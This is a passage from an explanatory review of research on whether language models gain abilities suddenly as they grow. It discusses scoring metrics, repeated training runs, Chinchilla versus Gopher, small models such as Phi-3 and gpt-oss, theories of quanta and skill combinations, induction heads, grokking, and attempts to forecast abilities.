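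Wei and colleagues also raised an objection about problems with several steps. If a model must get every step right, compounding may explain why its final answers suddenly improve. But on some tasks, its performance on the intermediate steps also rises abruptly above chance, which compounding over the steps doesn't explain. One possible reply is that each step is itself several tokens long, so the same formula applies within it. That could be right, but Schaeffer and colleagues tested only short sums and products, so the question remains open.

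### Smooth measures and repeated training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all of them. If pass-or-fail scoring caused every jump, none would appear under continuous metrics, but researchers have seen sharp changes in those metrics and in the loss on single examples. The review leaves open which of these sharp changes reflect a real change in how the model works.

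Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages mixed with a small set of invented biographies. How much the models learned from the biographies jumped at a certain model size, and the jump was visible in the loss. Learning also jumped when the researchers raised the share of biographies, so changing the training text could produce the same kind of threshold as changing the model's size.

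A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split a model's training loss into parts and found many abrupt improvements at different moments, which average out to a smooth line. The derivation of p^L assumes that a smooth average loss means smooth progress on each skill. This result weakens the case for that assumption, although the experiment followed training over time and didn't compare models of different sizes.

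Sun and Wang's (2025) result was closer to that of Schaeffer and colleagues. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of them. The average curves were continuous but wavy, and the largest models' scores declined on three benchmarks. However, averaging over thousands of models from different developers would blur any jumps that occurred at different sizes in different model families.

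The most direct test is to train the models again from different random parameters and see whether the jump comes at the same model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and with hints about each digit's position, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

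At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size. But a researcher with one run per size could see either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on which group each run fell into. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

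The researchers found a similar split in real language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the text, some runs of the smaller model scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. The others scored 25 percent, the level of guessing, or better. The larger model consistently reached about that level or higher. The smaller model's runs also split into two groups when measured by loss, and a statistical test showed that the split was unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the jump in scores therefore came from learning the multiple-choice format, which fits the suspicion that a shared skill made MMLU scores rise together across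 unrelated subjects.

These results come from small or partly reset models and may not carry over to systems like GPT-4. If they do, a continuous metric won't always turn a jump into a smooth curve, and what looks like a threshold in size is partly chance. A forecaster could then at best give the probability that a model of a certain size will have the ability.

Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size for the addition task, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the units that let a transformer relate tokens to one another. Models with a single layer added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never managed the longer sums, even when the researchers made that layer wider.

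## Similar abilities with fewer connections

The number of connections alone does not decide what a model can do. If it did, a smaller model could never beat a larger one, and two models of the same size would always have the same abilities. The single-layer models that Zhao and colleagues trained are small-scale counterexamples, and full-sized language models have repeatedly provided others.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

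The best-documented case comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind, which gave Chinchilla about the same training compute as Gopher but spent it on a smaller network and nearly five times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compares the two:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
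| Width | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 BIG-bench tasks, average | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TriviaQA, 64 solved examples | 61.3% | 72.3% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 solved examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse on four. On BIG-bench, it did worse on four of 62 tasks. Wei and colleagues list truthfulness, measured by TruthfulQA, as an ability that emerged in Gopher at 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on that test with a quarter as many, so the ability doesn't require 280 billion.

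The fitted scaling law predicts a lower loss for the smaller model because having a quarter of the parameters raises the loss by about 0.03 and training on the extra text lowers it by about 0.09.

Gopher was too big for its text because developers were following earlier advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. They had trained all their models on the same number of tokens with the same schedule, which made extra text look less useful than it is. The Chinchilla team found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each with ten times the compute. By then GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had all learned from roughly 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat all three on nearly every test.

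The resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that each count gave the same rule.

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, the tokenizer and the mix of text, and had only these two large runs to compare. Both networks have 80 layers, so Chinchilla has fewer connections only because its layers are narrower, and we can't tell from this result whether a shallower network would have done as well. Chinchilla also took as much compute to train as Gopher, so its success isn't evidence against scale in general.

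### PaLM with 62 billion parameters

PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version is a stronger case in one respect, because it had fewer parameters and used less training compute than the models it beat. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, while this PaLM model scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text was better, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into single digits helped. Nobody has trained versions of PaLM that each lack one of these features, because it would be too expensive, so the reasons are still guesses. The 14 tasks were selected from more than 200, so the results show that fewer connections can be enough for some abilities, but not that the smaller model was better overall.

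Thresholds also fell as methods improved. In the first experiments, instruction tuning helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Another group soon got a similar effect with 11 billion parameters, using a network in which one part reads the request and another writes the answer. Wei and colleagues point out that once researchers have discovered an ability, further work may bring it to smaller models.

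### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared models much further apart in size. They trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to do what users ask. The models first learned to imitate good responses written by contractors. The contractors then ranked different responses to the same prompt, and a separate network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language models to produce responses that this network scored highly. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with next-token training.

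Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion connections to those of the original GPT-3, which has the same basic design and 135 times as many connections. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers when the researchers gave GPT-3 solved examples to help it follow instructions. Someone who tried both models without knowing their sizes would probably have guessed that InstructGPT was larger.

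But people can prefer a model's answers even when the model has gained no new ability. A small model can know less than a large one and still be more helpful, because it answers the question instead of continuing the text. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training lowered scores on some benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, although mixing in some ordinary next-token training reversed most of the decline. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, even though such requests were rare in its post-training. GPT-3 could already do these things with careful prompting, so post-training seems to have made existing skills easier to use.

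### Equal loss, similar scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, propose that a model's abilities depend more on its loss than on its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same design and tokenizer. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave every copy 12 tests. When they plotted the scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curves. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less had similar scores if their loss was the same.

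On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues also trained 28 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens. Their scores followed the same curves, and on the four harder tests they stayed close to chance. The 6-billion-parameter model in the first experiment had as many connections as the largest of these, but it got past the threshold because it was trained on more text, 3 trillion tokens.

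In symbols, if L is the loss, η the threshold and f a function that rises as loss falls:

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

If every model in a series is trained on the same amount of text, loss depends only on size, so a threshold in loss looks exactly like a threshold in size. But the size needed to reach that loss depends on the amount of text. For example, suppose an ability needs a loss below 2.0. By the Hoffmann formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 200 billion parameters to reach it, while one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 13 billion.

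This undercuts the popular claim, because adding connections is only one way to lower the loss. It also supports the view that some abilities have real thresholds. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures, and the threshold remained. The measures were the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, summed this time over all four options. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score for giving every option 25 percent. A model that puts all its probability on one random option averages 1.5, so it can halve its score by spreading the probability evenly, without getting any better at picking the right answer.

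Learning the multiple-choice format explained much of the jump that Zhao and colleagues saw. It may also explain part of the MMLU threshold, but probably not all of it. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved steadily from the start, and GSM8K isn't multiple-choice. Du and colleagues think the four tests where scores rose late are harder.

Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the figure of 2.2 is not universal. The researchers also checked Meta's LLaMA models, using values read from published graphs. Most points for the four model sizes fell on the same curve, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

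### Same size, different abilities

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability either. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to adapt it to Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on text in the new language, and the other on a mix that included 20 percent English. Both reached almost the same loss in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the score of the version trained with English jumped eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's score never rose sharply.

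The version without English had lost most of its in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from solved examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues measured this with puzzles that contain no ordinary language, such as finding the largest number in a list. Including English in just the first tenth of the training was enough to prevent the damage. Both versions had the same number of connections and nearly the same loss.

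Rounding a model's parameters too coarsely can also destroy an ability without removing any connections. This rounding, called quantization, lets each parameter be stored in fewer binary digits (bits). According to Berti and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried it on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. With 4 bits per parameter, the models kept most of the abilities tested, but with 2 bits their accuracy often fell almost to chance.

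### In-context learning as the explanation

Lu and colleagues (2023) suspected that in-context learning explained most of the abilities that researchers had called emergent. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks, and separated the effects of solved examples, instruction tuning and step-by-step prompts. Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that relies on memory and one that tests the grammar of nonsense words. Lu's team concluded that the models had not developed separate reasoning abilities. They attributed the higher scores to in-context learning and to instruction tuning, which they believed improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

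Berti and colleagues respond that newer models have overtaken this research. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4 percent on GSM8K. These scores make it hard to argue that language models can't handle problems with several steps. But they are weak evidence that more connections produce this ability, because the models also went through extensive post-training, which could explain the scores at least as well.

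A better reply is that in-context learning itself tends to improve with model size. If improvement in this one general skill lets larger models pass dozens of tests, there are fewer surprises than the list from Wei and colleagues suggests, but one large surprise still needs explaining. Forecasters would then have one skill to track instead of dozens.

### Small models with GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores

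By April 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a model small enough to run on a phone, nearly matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU. It has 3.8 billion connections (parameters) and scored 69 percent, according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2024). GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent and probably has about 46 times as many connections. Older models of similar size had done no better than guessing on the test.

*Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes the innovation entirely to the training text, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic data (text written by language models). Phi-3-mini read 3.3 trillion tokens, or almost 900 per parameter. Chinchilla's ratio is far lower, at 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this is the best ratio only for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers exceed it to get a small model that is cheap to run. By the usual rule, training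 took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's compute, so Phi-3-mini had both fewer connections and less training compute than GPT-3.

Scientific American, reporting on the annual AI Index, says the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, about 140 times fewer. The 2022 figure is too high, because Chinchilla had already scored 67.6 percent with 70 billion parameters in March of that year. The reduction was closer to 18-fold, which is still remarkable for two years.

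Small models took longer to match GPT-4's score of 86.4 percent. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models and published their sizes. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and scored 90.0 percent on MMLU. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion and scored 85.3 percent. That is within about a point of GPT-4's score, with roughly one eighty-fifth of the connections if the leaks about GPT-4's size are right. However, the test conditions differed because the new models wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered.

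The two gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts and use only about 5 billion and 4 billion parameters per token, respectively. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Its number of connections therefore differs about twentyfold depending on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones.

Small commercial models have also improved, but companies usually keep their sizes secret. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5.4 nano scores 146.5 and GPT-4 scores about 126. "Nano" is OpenAI's name for its smallest versions, so this model probably has fewer connections than GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published the number.

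### Reasoning without extra connections

Recent models also gain from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its steps. This changes the values of the model's parameters without adding any. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that such training raised its R1-Zero model's score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Someone who saw only these scores might well have assumed that the second came from a much larger network.

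A model's performance can improve without any change to its parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have settings for how long to reason before answering. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-20b solved about 37 percent of the problems at the low setting and about 92 percent at the high one. The network was the same in both tests, but at the high setting it produced more tokens, and so did more arithmetic, before answering.

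Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on most tests. This is evidence that better models don't always need larger training runs. It is only indirect evidence that they don't need more connections, because OpenAI did not disclose either model's size.

### Leaked questions

High scores from small models are less impressive if the test questions were in their training data. MMLU has been public since 2020, so any later model may have trained on some of its questions and answers. The Chinchilla team worried that a model trained on more text was more likely to have had test passages in its training data, so in its own comparison it put less weight on tests of plain text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

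Leaks are less likely to explain the AIME result. The 2025 contest took place in February 2025, after the June 2024 knowledge cut-off that OpenAI gives for gpt-oss. Later stages of training could still have included the problems, unless the cut-off covers those stages too. Even then, a leak would have helped the model at both reasoning settings, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

### What more connections still add

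Larger models still usually do better when a developer keeps the training method the same. The Phi-3 versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 75 and 78 percent on MMLU, compared with 69 percent for Phi-3-mini, although they were also trained on more text (4.8 trillion tokens).

Post-training doesn't always make up for a lack of size, either. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence after receiving written feedback on an earlier attempt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

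| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

The standard errors are at most 1.3 points, so the advantage of the largest models is not due to chance. Instruction tuning hardly changed that advantage. People preferred the everyday answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3's, but a model of that size almost never succeeded at this task.

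A model's size should also matter for storing facts. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may need enough parameters to hold knowledge in compressed form before it can answer questions from memory. An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this, because larger models could memorise invented biographies that made up a smaller share of the training text. When the share was too small for a model, even repeating each fact thousands of times hardly helped.

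The most serious objection to the small models is that some of their abilities may come from larger ones. In distillation, a small model is trained on the output of a larger model. Phi-3's synthetic text probably came at least partly from larger models, and OpenAI says that its most advanced internal models informed the training of gpt-oss. Counting only the small model's connections then leaves out part of what produced its abilities. DeepSeek compared two ways of training a network with 32 billion parameters. The network scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when it was trained instead on answers from the much larger R1.

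Compression gives similar results. Berti and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues (2026) compressed a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to about the same memory size as Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1 billion. On a set of school science questions, the compressed model scored 55.0 percent and the small one 45.0 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that compression preserves features a small model never acquires on its own. A large network may therefore help in learning an ability, even if a much smaller one can hold it afterwards.

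## Explanations from theory and from inside the network

Some jumps remain when the metric changes, so scoring can't fully explain sudden abilities. The way networks learn must also allow a skill to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms for this, and researchers have observed a few of them in small networks.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

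Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. (The coarse rounding of parameters that goes by the same name is unrelated.)

Their model makes three assumptions. A network has either learned a quantum or not, with nothing in between. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. And usefulness follows a power law, so the share of text that depends on the k-th quantum is

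p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many quanta. The remaining avoidable loss comes from text that needs quanta the network lacks. Adding up those ever rarer cases gives a loss proportional to 1/N^α, which is a scaling law.

For example, suppose α is 1 and each quantum takes up a million parameters. The loss is 1 on text whose quantum is missing and 0 on all other text.

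| Parameters | Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss on text that needs quantum 5 | Quantum 50 | Quantum 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.058 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average loss falls by a factor of seven to ten at each step, but the loss on each kind of text drops from 1 to 0 all at once. Loss is already the smooth measure, so no other metric would remove these jumps. They are too small to see in the average, since learning quantum 500 lowers it by only about two millionths.

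No other theory supports the popular claim as strongly. A thousandfold increase in connections would bring a thousand times as many quanta, each learned suddenly. But the theory also requires a minimum number of training examples for each quantum, so extra connections are wasted if the text doesn't contain enough examples of the rarer ones. The theory also doesn't support the claim that new abilities are unpredictable. Michaud and colleagues point out that someone who could estimate how often the training text requires a skill could predict when the skill would appear.

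The first test of the idea used data built to fit it. In each of 500 subtasks, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was even or odd. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons wide, the average loss followed a power law, while individual subtasks went from unsolved to solved at a rough threshold. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that ordinary text has the same structure.

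The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the Pythia models, which have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at a single model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They can explain this by assuming that most tokens depend on many quanta, but they concede that it may be simpler to assume that learning is smooth throughout. They also concede that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

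*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. Another weakness is that the model assumes quanta are independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If a skill can be learned only after others, its frequency in the text is not enough to predict when it will appear.

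### Combinations of skills

Many of the abilities that surprise people, such as drawing a unicorn in code, as GPT-4 did, combine skills that are ordinary on their own. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain why such combinations should improve with scale. They assume the Hoffmann scaling law and work out what follows from it, without modeling training.

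Most of a large model's loss is the floor that no model can remove. A tenfold increase in both parameters and text lowers the total only slightly, but it roughly halves the part above the floor. Arora and Goyal argue that this part consists of misunderstandings. Their example is a sentence in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader knows at once that "they" are the councillors and so has no error, while a model that gives each reading a probability of one half has an error of 0.69.

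They then assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions can test that understanding. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that require that skill.

Suppose one model misunderstands 10 percent of passages and a model ten times larger misunderstands 5 percent. If the passages are paired at random and a pair counts as failed when either passage is misunderstood, the larger model fails on about 10 percent of pairs. This matches the smaller model's failure rate on single passages, so the theory guarantees at least as much competence from the larger model on pairs of skills as from the smaller model on single skills. The same holds for groups of four after another tenfold increase, and for groups of eight after a third.

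A thousandfold increase in connections would then take a model from single skills to groups of eight, but only if the training text also grew a thousandfold, which would raise training compute a millionfold. If only the connections increased, the unchanged amount of text would limit the model's improvement.

The theory gives good reason to expect new abilities. Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than the 13 trillion training tokens reported in the GPT-4 leak. A model that can handle even a tenth of those groups must combine skills in ways that its training text never did. But the improvement is gradual, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their result is a minimum level of performance that anyone could calculate in advance if the assumptions held.

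The assumption of random mixing is the hardest to accept, because skills in real writing tend to occur together. A page that needs calculus, for example, almost always needs algebra. Arora and Goyal also acknowledge that they can't say how quickly the loss falls on a particular kind of text, such as mathematics. The argument doesn't depend on a network being small, so it could apply to GPT-4, but it can't predict which combinations of skills GPT-4 should have mastered.

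Other theories do produce thresholds. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network and links two skills if a model can combine them directly. The model can also combine skills that are connected by a chain of links. If the links are random and average fewer than one per skill, every connected group is tiny. At 1.5 links per skill, one group contains about 58 percent of all skills, and at 2 links about 80 percent. A steady increase in links can therefore make many combinations possible within a narrow range of links per skill. The change is smoother for tasks that mix skills of different levels. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) derives a threshold in the number of training texts per skill. Both theories describe idealised skills, so they show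 how a threshold could arise but do not identify one in GPT-4.

### Circuits that form during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for sudden changes inside 34 transformers during training. They focused on a mechanism that requires two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the next one. The second, called an induction head, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that the same token will follow again.

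In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short stretch of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same stretch, the models also got better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

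One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their use of context barely improved. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models showed the improvement too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit from context. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar case in a small model, where the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the induction heads formed.

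Olsson and colleagues had weaker evidence for large models. It consisted mainly of correlations, such as the coincidence in timing, which sometimes rested on just 15 saved copies of a model. The change of design made less difference in larger models, and the researchers did not test the largest ones without their induction heads. Another mechanism that formed at the same time could be responsible.

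The gain of about 0.4 was nearly the same at every model size, except in the one-layer models. By this measure, adding connections to a model with two or more layers did not increase the benefit from context. The measure is narrow, though, because a larger model also predicts the 50th token better, so the difference can stay the same while the model improves at both positions.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inner workings of a network in which a sudden ability had been developing unseen long before it appeared. They studied delayed generalisation, or "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. They trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 200,000 parameters to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. (On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 is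 2.) The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent.

The finished network turned out to represent numbers as angles and to add them by rotation, using waves of just five frequencies. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and measure how well the network would have done with those five frequencies alone. They found three stages:

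- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums.
- From there to about pass 9,400, it built the rotation method while still relying partly on memorised answers. Its accuracy on new sums stayed low.
- From there to about pass 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped. The cause was weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks parameters and so favours the more economical method.

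The jump therefore came after the network had already learned the method. This supports the view that gradual progress can underlie a sudden ability, but it helps little with forecasting. Nanda and colleagues could track the hidden progress only because they already knew how the finished network worked, and they say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. They also did much of the analysis by hand, on a network probably millions of times smaller than GPT-4.

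In both studies, the jumps happened during training, while the number of connections stayed the same. The popular claim is about jumps between finished models of different sizes. A jump during training can look like a jump between sizes if a larger network acquires a skill earlier and the developer stops training every model at the same point. This can happen with the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found. Induction heads wouldn't produce this effect, because they form in the first 1 or 2 percent of a large model's training.

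### A minimum number of layers

Some limits remain however long a network trains. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied questions that require following a chain, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" He proved that, under simplified rules for how attention works, a transformer can't follow a chain of D steps unless

number of layers ≥ log₃(2D)

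To reach the end of the chain, the network has to collect every link, and each layer can at most triple the number collected so far. The minimum is three layers for five steps, five layers for 100 steps and seven layers for 1,000 steps. Real networks probably need more, because the proof assumes a layer can copy everything it finds.

Muşat calls this proof a "very strong counterargument" to the view that emergent abilities are a mirage. It shows that some thresholds are real, because a shallow network can't collect the information the task requires, whichever metric is used. But Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps came from the metric, and a proof about one task doesn't contradict that.

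The proof gives even less support to the popular claim, because its threshold is a number of layers. By the usual rule of thumb, making every layer about 32 times wider multiplies the connections by a thousand, but the network is still too shallow. The threshold is also predictable, since anyone can calculate it before training begins.

Having enough layers doesn't guarantee success either. Muşat trained 64 networks with one to eight layers to give only the final link of a three-step chain, and all of them failed. Networks that were also trained to give the intermediate links did learn to follow chains, and the later links required more layers.

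The bound can't explain the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 12 layers, has enough layers for a chain of more than 250,000 steps. A harder task might require many more layers, but Muşat's proof doesn't cover such a task.

### Chance differences between training runs

Even a real threshold is hard to locate if luck affects whether a network learns the skill. Zhao and colleagues found that when networks of the same size are trained repeatedly, some runs can succeed while others fail. In that case, making the network larger may only raise the chance of success.

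If that chance is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes, a developer who trains one model per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. The results would show a clean threshold even though the chance of success rose evenly. In most other cases, the ability would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

This happened in an experiment on counting, where researchers trained 250 networks at each size. With the same data and settings, scores jumped suddenly with size for one random starting point and followed a nearly straight line for another. At some sizes, making the networks wider lowered the average score, although the average among successful runs kept rising. Changing odds of success might also explain part of the pattern in tasks like Hindsight Neglect, where scores fall with size and then recover, but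 nobody has retrained models of that size often enough to check.

In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. For "The dog that can bark has slept", the correct rule gives "Has the dog that can bark slept?" The wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb and gives "Can the dog that bark has slept?" Most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. The extra layers made the networks more consistent, but which rule they followed depended on chance.

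Developers can't afford to train a model of GPT-4's size hundreds of times. In the addition experiments, most training runs succeeded at larger sizes, so the random start may matter little for skills that GPT-4 has mastered easily. It matters more near the size at which models begin to succeed. If GPT-3.5 lacked some ability, a second GPT-3.5 trained from a different random start might have had it.

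### A simpler description inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling any of these jumps emergence based on a score alone. They first want evidence of a simpler description inside the network, like describing a fluid by its pressure and flow. That evidence could be a compressed representation that the network uses, or a small set of building blocks that it combines in many ways.

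They also doubt the comparison with boiling water, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both. A jump can also have an ordinary cause. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until its last loop is in place, and nobody would call its sudden success emergent. The training text also contains so much knowledge that it is unclear how surprising a language model's abilities should be, or how much of them is left for size to explain.

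One example is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in size. Later work described this representation as a "bag of heuristics", and there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 can do things that GPT-3.5 can't may reasonably see this as a dispute about a word. But the popular claim is persuasive because of an idea taken from physics, that enough connections turn a network into a different kind of thing, and that idea requires evidence from inside the network. The clock-addition network comes close to providing such evidence, because it uses five frequencies in place of a table of 12,769 answers. Outsiders can't examine GPT-4 in the same way, because OpenAI hasn't released its parameters.

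## Attempts to predict abilities before training

Researchers can test whether new abilities are predictable by making forecasts from smaller models and comparing them with what larger models actually do. They don't need access to GPT-4's parameters for this.

A correct forecast proves less the more the forecaster already knew. Fitting a curve to published results proves little, because a flexible formula can match almost any set of points. A better test is to fit the curve to the smaller models in a series and use it to predict the score of the largest. But researchers usually know that score already, and they may settle on a formula that happens to suit it. Publishing the forecast before the larger model exists avoids this problem. It is much harder still to name an ability that no test yet measures and predict which model will have it. The main methods developed since GPT-4 don't attempt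 this, because they all start from an existing test.

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 covered only problems that smaller models sometimes solved. Much of the later work tries to overcome that limit.

### Counting very rare successes

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low success rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, until it had succeeded once or twice, and they stopped after about 100,000 attempts if it had not. One success in 40,000 attempts gives a success rate of 0.0025 percent.

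They trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with ordinary text. For each question they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ e^(−c × N^(−α))

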